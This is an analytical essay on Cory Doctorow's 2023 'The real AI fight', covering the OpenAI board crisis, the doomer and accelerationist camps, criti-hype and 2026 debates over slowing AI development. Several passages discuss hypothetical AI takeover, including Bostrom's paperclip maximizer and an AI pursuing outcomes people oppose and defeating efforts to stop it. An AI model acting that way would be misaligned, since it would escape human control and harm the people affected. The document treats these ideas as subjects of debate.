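# Cory Doctorow on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis and "the real AI fight"

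## What was the OpenAI crisis that Doctorow wrote about, and was it a fight over ideology?

Cory Doctorow is a Canadian-British science fiction novelist, journalist and activist who has campaigned for decades against the power of large technology companies. He published the essay *The real AI fight* on his blog, Pluralistic, on 27 November 2023. Ten days earlier, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, only to rehire him five days later. Doctorow argued that the two camps the press saw behind the firing, people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up, share a mistaken belief about what AI will become. He argued that the conflict that matters is between both these camps and the people AI harms now.

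Doctorow based his argument on an account of why Altman lost his job. Most of the evidence about the firing came out later, some of it under oath, and it points mostly, but not entirely, to causes other than ideology.

### Five days in November

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it restructured so that a company under the nonprofit could take investors' money, and Microsoft later invested billions. The nonprofit's board kept control. OpenAI (2023) noted in its announcement of Altman's departure that most of the directors were independent and held no shares. The board's duty was to the mission, and it could fire the chief executive without investors' approval.

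By November 2023 departures had shrunk the board to six people, so four votes made a majority. Three members worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

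On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors fired Altman. They said publicly that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but they gave no other reason and no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, expecting him to stay on as an employee, but he quit the same day.

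Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, and on Sunday he was back at headquarters to negotiate. The directors instead appointed a second interim chief, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman their own new research unit and said it would hire OpenAI staff who wanted to follow. On Monday employees circulated a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Of the company's 770 people, 745 signed it, including Sutskever, who publicly apologised for his part in the firing. The signatories also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the firing put the sale in doubt.

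Shear held the post for about 72 hours. Fortune (2023) reported that he was "deeply pleased" to hand it back and described Altman's return as the path that maximised safety. Altman was chief executive again on 22 November, at first without a seat on the board. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, and the new directors promised an independent review, according to messages from Altman and Taylor that OpenAI published.

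### The story of two camps

The board had explained almost nothing, so explanations came from news reports. Bloomberg, citing an unnamed source, reported that Altman and the directors had disagreed about AI safety, the speed of development and how far to commercialise the technology. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* repeated this account. Other reports that week linked the firing to a secret research project called Q* and to a warning about its dangers that the board had supposedly received. These reports made it easy to cast the crisis as a war between two movements.

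Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Part of the movement works on risks from AI, and Doctorow uses its name for everyone he calls doomers, people who think advanced AI may kill or enslave humanity. They fear superintelligence, a hypothetical AI, conscious or not, that is far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Their remedy is AI safety, which generally means work to keep powerful AI systems from causing serious harm. Doctorow mostly uses the term to mean efforts against a hostile superintelligence. Accelerationists, who call their view "effective accelerationism" or e/acc, want companies to build AI faster and with fewer restraints. Doctorow says both groups expect superintelligence to grow out of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LLMs learn from huge amounts of text to predict what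 comes next.

Doctorow repeats the press account but distances himself from it. He writes that the debate between the camps was "allegedly at the center of the drama", that Altman "is said to be" an accelerationist whom the altruists forced out, and that an ideological battle over AI is what "we're told" the affair was. Still, his scorn is for the debate, and he does not ask whether it caused the firing. He never mentions the reason the board gave, or Shear's public denial that a dispute over safety lay behind the firing, although both had been in print for a week. That is a little odd, because both would have helped him argue that the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists was a sideshow even at OpenAI.

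The story also has details that do not fit. The essay says the altruists were "bested, ousted, and replaced" by Summers. Three of the four directors who fired Altman did leave, but D'Angelo, who had voted with them, kept his seat, which would be odd if the aim was to remove altruists. The quote describes the outcome more accurately than the people involved. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, later testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

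Altman is also hard to describe as an accelerationist. Writing for the Associated Press the day after the firing, O'Brien (2023) described him as a sought-after voice on both the promise and the dangers of AI. Altman had spoken to the US Congress about those dangers and had attended the AI Safety Summit in Britain only weeks before he was fired. Some of his critics thought he was warning about the technology while building it as fast as he could, but that is a charge of inconsistency or ambition, and it does not make him a follower of e/acc.

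### Why the board fired him

Shear was the first person with some claim to know who denied the ideological account. He had asked the directors for their reasoning before taking the job. In a post reproduced in Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023), he wrote that they "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that their reasoning was completely different. Readers noticed at once that the word "specific" leaves room for a general unease about safety, and Shear was relaying what others had told him. His next sentence is harder to reconcile with the ideological account. He wrote that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models, and directors who had just deposed Altman to slow the company down would hardly have given him that support.

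The review that the new board had promised, carried out by the law firm WilmerHale, reached a similar conclusion in March 2024. The firm interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI released, WilmerHale found that the directors fired Altman because trust between him and them had broken down. The decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", nor out of concerns about the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also found that the old board's statement about candour accurately gave its reasons. It concluded that the directors had acted within their powers but too fast and without hearing Altman out, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

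There are reasons to be cautious about this finding. The committee in charge of the review consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. The public has only the company's summary, and the New Yorker later reported that the review produced no written report. OpenAI had good reason to say that its products were never the problem. It had much less reason to confirm that the directors had lost trust in its chief executive and had said so truthfully, which is the half of the finding that bears on motive. Toner and McCauley did not dispute it. In a joint reply printed by Techlife News in *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION* (2024), they said that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

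Two months later, Toner gave more details on a podcast, *The TED AI Show*. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company, and in some cases lied outright. The directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, Fortune (2024) reported. They had not known that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, even as he presented himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI. Newsio (2024) quotes Toner as speaking for "all four of us who fired him", including D'Angelo. By the following year, Fortune (2025) observed, attention had shifted from the board's complaints to doubts about Altman's fitness to lead raised by senior executives, including Murati and Sutskever.

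Much of this later came up in sworn testimony. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, had sued the company in 2024 for betraying its nonprofit mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes a courtroom contest over whether anyone could trust either man to put safety ahead of money and control. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had filed them too late. The jury did not rule on the merits of the claims or settle any questions about the firing, so the testimony matters more here than the verdict.

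Sutskever's account is the most detailed. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he describes a 52-page memo he wrote for the three outside directors, most likely at D'Angelo's request. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman. He had been considering this for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The passages read out in the deposition are largely about management: conflicting promises to two researchers about how the company would run, a refusal to settle who would lead research, and retaliation for critical feedback.

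The former directors' evidence at the trial matched his. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Toner, in video testimony, described a "pattern of behavior" with no single cause, involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes her fuller list, which adds manipulation of the board's processes and complaints from two senior managers. McCauley said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

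These accounts are less independent than they look, because Murati was the main source for the case against Altman. Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from her. He took her word for events he had not witnessed, and it did not occur to him to check with the other people involved. Murati later gave evidence herself, saying that Altman told one person one thing and the next person the opposite, and that he at times deceived her. But she had wanted him to stay, and had pressed the directors in 2023 for a better justification for firing him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

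Altman denied the central charge. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and attributed the trouble to misunderstandings. Quartz (2026) reports that he called the firing an "incredible betrayal" for which the directors had given him little justification. Whether he lied, and how badly, remains in dispute, but the witnesses closely agree that the directors acted because they had stopped believing him.

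### Where distrust and AI risk meet

The press's ideological account had some basis, because the directors thought Altman had been dishonest about some safety matters. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company.

The clearest example concerns an internal board that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Sutskever's memo had a section on what appears to be the same episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced days before the firing. Under questioning, he conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. The remaining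 evidence is Murati's sworn testimony that Altman misreported the lawyers' view. It does not establish that an unreviewed model reached the public, let alone a dangerous one.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits, told the jury that if the allegation were true, a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be perfectly safe. A director can reach that view without any opinion about superintelligence, simply by expecting a chief executive to report truthfully on whether the checks took place. WilmerHale's finding and Toner's complaint can both be right, because the directors could object to false statements about safety checks without believing that any particular product was unsafe.

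Beliefs about AI do change how much a false statement matters. Someone who expects AI to transform the world will tolerate less evasion from the person building it than someone who thinks OpenAI sells a clever text predictor. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher". The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to co-found its rival Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the investigation found people close to Altman asking whether they could trust him with the technology as well as with the company.

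The best evidence that ideology played a part comes from what happened after the firing. Sutskever recalled that on the Saturday or Sunday the board discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, which presents itself as the more safety-minded company, and letting Anthropic's leaders take over. He opposed the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Practical obstacles ended the talks. He also recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, and Toner replying, in effect, that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. These are Sutskever's recollections, given in answer to questions from OpenAI's lawyer while he still held a financial stake in the company. If they are accurate, Toner was taking the nonprofit's charge literally. A board that answers to humanity might prefer no company to a bad one, a position that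 investors and accelerationists would reject.

Even so, the four directors were hardly a united faction. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that Sutskever remembered as criticising OpenAI and praising Anthropic. He thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed it with Altman, and at one point supported asking her to leave the board. Within weeks, he and Toner voted together to fire Altman. Concern about AI risk may well explain what some of the directors were prepared to lose after they fired him, but it explains why the four acted together much less well than the reason they gave that day.

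## Why does Doctorow put doomers and accelerationists on the same side?

Doctorow's case against the two camps would stand even if neither had anything to do with Altman's firing, because it concerns what they believe. The argument of the Pluralistic essay has three premises:

1. Doomers and accelerationists both believe that more computing power and more data will turn LLMs into a conscious being, and then into a superintelligence.
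2. That belief is absurd.
3. Two positions that look far apart are nearly the same if a third lies much further away.

Doctorow concludes that doomers and accelerationists are "effectively standing on the same spot", very far from the people who worry about the harm AI does now.

Doctorow calls the belief absurd, writing that expecting a next-word predictor to become conscious if its makers feed it enough is like expecting to get a locomotive by breeding faster and faster horses. He accepts that the predictor can steadily improve but denies that improvement will ever make it a different kind of thing. He links the comparison to a column he wrote for the magazine Locus in July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT.

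Doctorow supports the claim about distance with a joke and a piece of history. Programmers say there are 10 kinds of people, those who understand binary and those who don't, because "10" in binary means two. Doctorow points out that "10" means three in base three and four in base four, so each higher base adds another kind of person to the joke. He then turns to Red Jacket, a Seneca leader who in 1805 answered a missionary seeking permission to preach to his people. Red Jacket took the quarrels among Christian sects as evidence that none of them had the one true faith, and that his own people's religion might be equal to theirs.

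Neither example quite shows that the two AI camps are close together. The joke shows only that there may be more sides than the two in the news. Red Jacket needed the differences among Christians to be real, since they were his evidence, whereas Doctorow wants his readers to treat the differences between the AI camps as trivial. The examples do support the smaller claim that the press had left somebody out.

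### White's essay and Torres's map

Doctorow credits this point to Molly White, a software engineer and critic of the technology industry, and to *Effective obfuscation*, an essay in her newsletter Citation Needed. White argued that both movements assume a super-powerful AGI is imminent, which leaves little room to discuss underpaid "ghost labor", biased algorithms and the eroding rights of artists. She called this "incredibly convenient" for those who profit from AI. Doctorow repeats her list and that remark.

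Doctorow leaves out most of White's other reasons. She spends more of her essay on what the two philosophies allow people to excuse. An effective altruist can justify working for a weapons maker because the salary will fund good causes, and some prominent ones justified spending £15 million on a manor house for conferences. An accelerationist can condemn any restraint on a profitable industry as a delay to life-saving technology. She objects that both philosophies suit the rich, which would still be true if superintelligence arrived next year. Doctorow himself added the horse comparison and the idea that both camps expect LLMs to become conscious once they have enough data. But White had already mixed consciousness with ability by defining AGI as "a truly sentient, hyperintelligent artificial being".

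In December 2023 the philosopher Émile Torres described the two camps in much the same way in Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Torres wrote that on a five-foot-square map of ideologies, they would be about an inch apart, and both would be about three feet from AI ethics. Unlike Doctorow, Torres starts from what the camps want. Leading figures in both want civilisation to spread through space, use ever more energy and perhaps leave biology behind. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, makes a moral case for settling space. Guillaume Verdon, who helped start e/acc under the name Beff Jezos, wants humanity to develop interstellar transport. Torres calls their quarrel a family dispute and cites Emmett Shear, who was OpenAI's chief executive for 72 hours and is a self-described doomer who is "basically e/acc on literally everything" apart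 from the creation of human-level AI.

Doomers who simply don't want to die are harder to classify this way. Torres is describing longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, and acknowledges that effective altruism also includes many people who care mainly about global poverty or animal welfare. Someone can fear AI without wanting to colonize space. Still, Torres's argument is better than Doctorow's because it doesn't require anyone to believe that a chatbot will become conscious.

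### Do both camps expect a machine to wake up?

Many doomers' fears do not depend on AI becoming conscious. Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who donates to AI safety work, told The Free Press in December 2023 that AI "is going to kill us" and explained, "Whatever goal it has, if it's much smarter than you, it will beat you." This argument is about intelligence, and would apply equally to a machine that feels nothing. However, the reporter had mentioned AI developing "maybe even a consciousness" when introducing the doomers' worry, so Doctorow was not alone in linking that worry to consciousness.

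He also mocks the doomers' "paperclip-maximizing apocalypse", a reference to a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. In it, an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, people included. The point is that an AI could do this without malice or an inner life. Torres quotes Bostrom describing another catastrophe, in which machines replace biological intelligence but "lack consciousness", so Bostrom evidently thinks that a superintelligence could be unconscious.

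The fear also predates LLMs. Longtermists had spent some twenty years developing arguments about dangerous AGI by the time Torres wrote, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known doomer, founded his institute in 2000. Doctorow is right that many people now see LLMs as the most likely route to AGI. But their makers no longer rely only on more text and computing power. They also train the models by trial and error on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and connect them to other software.

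The premise fits accelerationists no better. Doctorow writes that they also expect superintelligences "with the potential to annihilate or enslave humanity", and that both camps believe in the "certain coming" of the apocalypse. But Verdon puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero", and the investor Marc Andreessen, another leading accelerationist, announced the "good news" that AI will not destroy the world.

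White was more careful than Doctorow about who belongs in which camp. She warned in a footnote, which Doctorow left out, that people define "AI safety" in many contradictory ways and that most who care about responsible AI are not effective altruists. If claims about consciousness and certain doom are set aside, both camps still expect AI, probably built on LLMs, to become enormously more capable. That is a substantial shared belief, and in 2023 Doctorow could reasonably call it unproven.

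### Faster horses and the Riemann hypothesis

Doctorow's comparison with horses covers at least three different predictions: that AI will match or exceed people at most intellectual work, that it will be conscious, and that it will take control away from people. Evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

The comparison has aged badly on capability. Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, who don't admire AI's recent mathematical results, list some of them in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI followed in September with a proof of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. People argued over how much of the credit for the proof belonged to human mathematicians.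 In October the company released hundreds more solutions to open questions.

Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, states where a certain function equals zero, and this determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. According to McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof within a day. The night before the announcement, someone at dinner had asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years off. He titled his blog post on the news *The stochastic parrots have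 apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), mocking a dismissive name for LLMs from a 2021 paper co-written by Emily Bender, a linguist Doctorow relies on in his essay.

At Harvard in September 2026, Doctorow praised the "super-cool, interesting" things the latest models can do, as Larkin (2026) reports in *Digital life doesn't have to be this way*. He now objects to how LLMs do them. In *Is There Life After AI?* (2026), a Jacobin interview from 29 October, he calls LLMs "theory-free". Programmers of earlier AI first wrote a model of their subject, such as a chessboard with its pieces and rules, and then used statistics to improve the play. The makers of LLMs skip the model and have computers look for correlations in everything they can collect. Suppose A seems to cause B, but A and a second factor actually cause it together, and those two factors coincide 99.9999 percent of the time.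 The theory-free remedy is to add data until the rare exceptions show up. Doctorow says this approach is why an LLM playing chess will sometimes put a piece on a square where it already has one. In *Textured* (2026) he calls it "remarkable and amazing" how well guessing words works, but maintains that the method has "hard limits".

The Riemann proof is hard to reconcile with this account. Lean rejects illegal moves, and the finished proof contains none. Doctorow could answer that Lean is an explicit set of rules written by people, like the chess program he describes, so the word-guesser succeeded only with the help of an old-fashioned rule book. That is a fair point about how the system works, but the rules only determine whether a step is legal. Endless legal steps lead nowhere, and the models had to find a sequence that formed a proof, which nobody had done in 167 years. Either "theory-free"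 describes the models' work poorly, or theory-free methods can do much more than he suggests.

De Toffoli and Duede come closest to defending him. They argue that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight, and that the AI proofs meet neither standard. They have a case. According to Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, Alpöge held back a 250,000-page draft that he regarded as "slop". The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." But their complaint is about what mathematicians have gained from the proof. It gives no reason to doubt the theorem or the ability of the system that helped prove it.

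An LLM's mathematics has no bearing on whether it is conscious, because a proof is equally valid whether or not its producer felt anything. Doctorow conceded in 2023 that, as a materialist, he was prepared to think that humans might make something that replicates whatever process makes him himself, but he has not extended this to LLMs. In *The Claude Delusion* (2026), he writes that they "cannot form intent" and have nothing to form it with. On this view, people who talk to a chatbot are the ones hallucinating, because they imagine a person at the other end.

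The two positions are compatible, and respected researchers share his skepticism about conscious AI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. But experts disagree far too much to call the opposite view "absurd." Eric Schwitzgebel surveys the disagreement in *AI and Consciousness* (2025). In 2023, the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25 percent. A team that included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio saw "no obvious technological barriers" to it, and Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, thinks AI is already conscious.

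For an AI to take over, it would have to pursue an outcome that people oppose, and they would have to fail to stop it. That doesn't require consciousness, but it does require more than mathematical skill. The Riemann proof shows neither condition, though it does weaken one reason for dismissing the danger, namely that a word-guesser could never outthink anyone who mattered. Doctorow would presumably reply that a system without intent cannot plot. But a chess program has no intent in his sense either, and it beats nearly everyone because it reliably picks moves that lead to winning positions. Doctorow himself told Jacobin that people call a machine "AI" while it does something they think only a conscious mind can do, and drop the label once they see it managing without one. If so, a system's lack of a mind is little reason to feel safe. Yet in July 2026, on This Is Hell!'s *How To Think About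 AI Before It's Too Late*, he still described the fear as one of a program "waking up and becoming God".

### How far apart are the camps?

Doctorow imagines a graph of positions on AI but never labels its axes, and the distances between positions depend on what the axes measure. California's SB 53 can serve as an example. The law requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report safety incidents within 15 days (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, November 2026). The scores below, from 0 for a firm no to 10 for a firm yes, are invented, but they follow what the camps have said about forecasts and regulation in general.

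| Question | Doomers | Accelerationists | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is superintelligence coming within decades? | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Will AI cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction? | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Should the state impose a law like SB 53? | 9 | 1 | 7 |

On the arrival of superintelligence, doomers and accelerationists are one point apart, and the AI ethics camp is at least seven points from either. Doctorow's graph shows this grouping. On catastrophe, however, the accelerationists are close to the AI ethics camp, and the doomers are on their own.

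The camps divide in a third way over the law. Doomers would probably support it and wish it were stronger. Torres explains, in the same article that places the camps an inch apart, that most accelerationists are libertarians who think such rules are pointless at best. The AI ethics camp would probably welcome the whistleblower protections and incident reports, but object that the law is mainly about catastrophes and does little about biased or exploitative systems. Doomers and AI ethicists therefore differ over the law, but both disagree much more with the accelerationists.

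Putting doomers and accelerationists on the same side makes sense for someone deciding what newspapers should write about, since both camps want to talk about superintelligence, but it is a bad guide for a legislator counting votes. FQxI's *Could AI Become Conscious?* (2026) noted that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the pace at which they improve AI, and that Altman said much the same later that day. Doctorow responded within days in *On the sincerity of AI bosses* (2026). He described a splitting coalition of sincere believers and cynics, in which the chip maker Nvidia was at odds with its best customers because they wanted everyone to stop buying its products. He still thought the fear of a machine awakening was nonsense, but he was now describing something much larger than a disagreement over details, a dispute among AI's backers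 over whether the industry should keep growing at full speed.

Some people do not fit on Doctorow's graph. In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely treats AI as an existential risk, as the doomers do, and argues that managing it will mean taking on the AI industry's concentrated power, which also concerns Doctorow.

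## Do warnings of AI catastrophe serve as advertising for AI companies?

Doctorow thinks superintelligence is a fantasy. He argues that people who sell AI keep warning that it might kill everyone because the warnings help them sell it. He borrows the idea from *You're Doing it Wrong*, an essay on "criti-hype" by Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. Criti-hype is criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product but treats them as bad news. Doctorow quotes Vinsel's description of it as "taking press releases from startups and covering them with hellscapes". Vice, introducing a podcast episode on Vinsel's idea, said that people tell you a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something".

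Vinsel was complaining about critics who believe the marketing. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he criticized them again in 2024 for studying the latest hyped technologies instead of the ones already causing harm. Such critics may be honest and gain nothing from sales of the technology. Vice's remark is about the sellers, and it adds a motive. Doctorow uses "criti-hype" for both.

### The pitch to investors and employers

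Doctorow explained how the advertising works in *How the Writers Guild sunk AI's ship*, an essay from October 2023, just after Hollywood's writers had ended a 148-day strike. He called the months of news about AI threatening writers' jobs "a gift from the heavens" for the AI industry. Investors who hear that AI will put every scriptwriter out of work within five years conclude that the technology is powerful and invest in it. Employers who hear the same thing buy a licence, hoping to fire their own workers. AI companies needed both audiences because they were spending tens of billions of dollars on chips, data centres and salaries, and had to persuade new investors to put in hundreds of billions more.

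Doctorow treats "AI Safety" as the same pitch taken further. In his parody, the companies announce, "Our technology is so powerful that it endangers the human race," and invite the public to invest in it and use it to replace their workers. He calls this "pure criti-hype". He exempts AI ethics, because complaints about bias, confident falsehoods and the need for constant supervision make the product look worse. He compares AI safety warnings to the criticism of Facebook, whose critics, he says, helped it charge advertisers 40 percent more by claiming that its ads could control minds. He was still using this comparison in June 2026, when he imagined, in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced*, Altman and Amodei telling investors from the Gulf states to listen to the two men's critics, who would confirm that they were doing something extraordinary.

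The argument is more convincing about investors than about employers. An investor may be impressed by a machine that could outwit humanity and assume that it won't. But a manager choosing software for a call centre wants something cheap, reliable and obedient. The striking writers' fears were good advertising to that manager because the writers feared what the manager hoped for. A warning that the software may turn on its owners is much stranger advertising, and Doctorow's strike essay gives no example of a customer who bought AI because of such a warning.

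In the November Pluralistic essay, Doctorow accuses the "AI safety" crowd of making a "self-serving marketing claim" that their software is about to become self-aware and is therefore a good investment and a good product. He faults critics for starting from that claim instead of disputing it. He praises Emily Bender for cataloguing offenders, such as newspaper reporters who repeat Altman's unsubstantiated claims.

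Bender supports Doctorow's point that journalists are credulous, but she gives less support to his claim that the industry is cynical. He also quotes her description of the superintelligence debate as "billionaires throwing money at the hope" of bringing their childhood science fiction to life, and billionaires who spend their own money this way are presumably sincere. Doctorow himself refers to "superintelligence true-believers" a little later. He was already offering two explanations in 2023, salesmanship and delusion, without saying how they fit together.

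### The moratorium argument

By September 2026 Amodei and Altman were asking for AI development to slow down, which seems odd if their aim was to sell more AI. On 16 September, in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, Doctorow (2026) explained the request by arguing that the companies would profit from being told to stop.

He doubts that the companies can ever make money, but grants for the sake of argument that they will soon earn more from customers than it costs to serve them. He says they would still have to keep spending, because customers can leave so easily. When Anthropic released a major update to Claude, he writes, OpenAI's best customers switched almost overnight. At the CES electronics fair, he asked makers of AI gadgets what they would do if their chatbot supplier raised its prices, and all of them said they could change suppliers with a click. A company that stops building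 and tries to collect its profits will lose its customers to whoever releases the next model.

The companies could agree to stop, but Doctorow sees two obstacles. Antitrust law forbids competitors to make such a pact, and the companies would still face competition from Chinese open-weight models, which customers can run on their own computers and which he puts only four months behind the best American ones. He argues that a ban on superintelligence would remove both obstacles. Once a government accepts that superintelligence threatens humanity, he says, it "must" grant the companies a consent decree, a legal settlement that would protect them from antitrust claims, and it would also ban the open models. He adds that large technology companies have a history of avoiding competition, including a secret agreement not to poach one another's engineers.

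This theory differs from the one in the strike essay. Advertising is supposed to raise money for the next model, and a moratorium would prevent anyone from building it. Doctorow told Salon in June that investors slash the value of a company's shares once it stops growing. If so, Altman would be taking a large risk by promising investors a godlike AI and then asking the government to forbid it. A company might reasonably switch from advertising to seeking a moratorium when money runs short, but then the same warnings would serve two opposed purposes, and we would need other evidence to tell which one the company had in mind.

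Evidence on switching is mixed. According to R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, businesses that build on large models all complain of high switching costs. Both accounts could be true if, as the blog post *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing* suggests, the models are easy to swap but the contracts and the connections to a customer's other systems are not. The gadget makers at CES may have had few such contracts or connections.

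If switching is as easy as Doctorow says, though, a moratorium would help the companies less than he thinks. Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion a year more than they spend on serving customers, but spend $12 billion a year developing their next models, so each loses $2 billion. Banning new models would turn each loss into a $10 billion profit if prices held up. But if the two models are about equally good and customers can switch easily, each company can take the other's customers by charging slightly less, reducing that profit. The companies might still be better off than before, but to keep the whole profit they would need permission to fix prices, and fear of superintelligence doesn't justify giving them that permission.

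A frightened government would also have alternatives to what Doctorow says it "must" do. It could limit the training of new models by law, so companies would not need a pact or an antitrust exemption. Banning open models would also be difficult. Marcus, a prominent critic of LLMs, writes "Good luck with that", because people would keep using them on the dark web and in countries without a ban. But even a ban that some people evaded could still be worth a lot to American AI companies, since customers such as banks are unlikely to get their software from the dark web.

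The companies are asking for less than a moratorium. Altman and Amodei called for "pacing" the development of the most advanced AI to improve oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Anthropic also committed to independent evaluators, according to the headline of Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Hsiao (2026), in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*, wrote that the companies want a coordinated slowdown they say they cannot arrange alone. Doctorow would expect a would-be cartel to say this, but a truly frightened company would say it too, because stopping alone would give a rival the lead.

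### Believers and cynics

The argument over sincerity had begun the week before. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned, saying that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, writing: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the chance above 10 percent within a decade and admitted that the company did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that employees were generally more worried the more senior they were.

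In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport treated the warnings as sincere and was appalled. He does not believe that agents built on LLMs can become superintelligent on their own, but he thinks money poorly explains the companies' behaviour. He considers agents dangerous when they have hacking tools and few safeguards and run for days without supervision. He claims that the companies could stop developing such agents with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue", and suspects that they continue because they hope to summon a "digital deity". The next day, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he wrote that talking to people connected with the companies had strengthened this view, although he allowed that OpenAI's interest in going public might also have played a part.

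Newport gives no figures for the claim about revenue. The claim is plausible for agents with their safeguards removed, but less so for agents that can work unattended for days, because many employers would like to buy those.

David Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, also rejected the idea that the warnings were only marketing. "These guys do believe what they are saying," he wrote. Karpf wants to slow the industry by fighting the construction of data centres, and he considers the people issuing the warnings ideologues who have talked one another into extreme beliefs. He argued that their sincerity gives nobody else a reason to believe them. He also thought that their warnings would lead to more marketing hype whether they wanted it or not. He noted that Coxon had left a very well-paid job to give his warning, but expected him to have another one in AI safety within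 a week.

Doctorow replied on 17 September, after hearing Newport on a podcast. He conceded that Newport "makes a good case" and that some AI bosses are "genuinely high on their own supply". But he argued that believers can share their boardrooms with cynics, who spread the scare story because it makes "modestly useful utility software" look capable of replacing a whole workforce. He said each group thinks it is using the other, and both are right up to a point. He compared them to Mike Pence and Donald Trump, who worked together in the White House despite having little in common.

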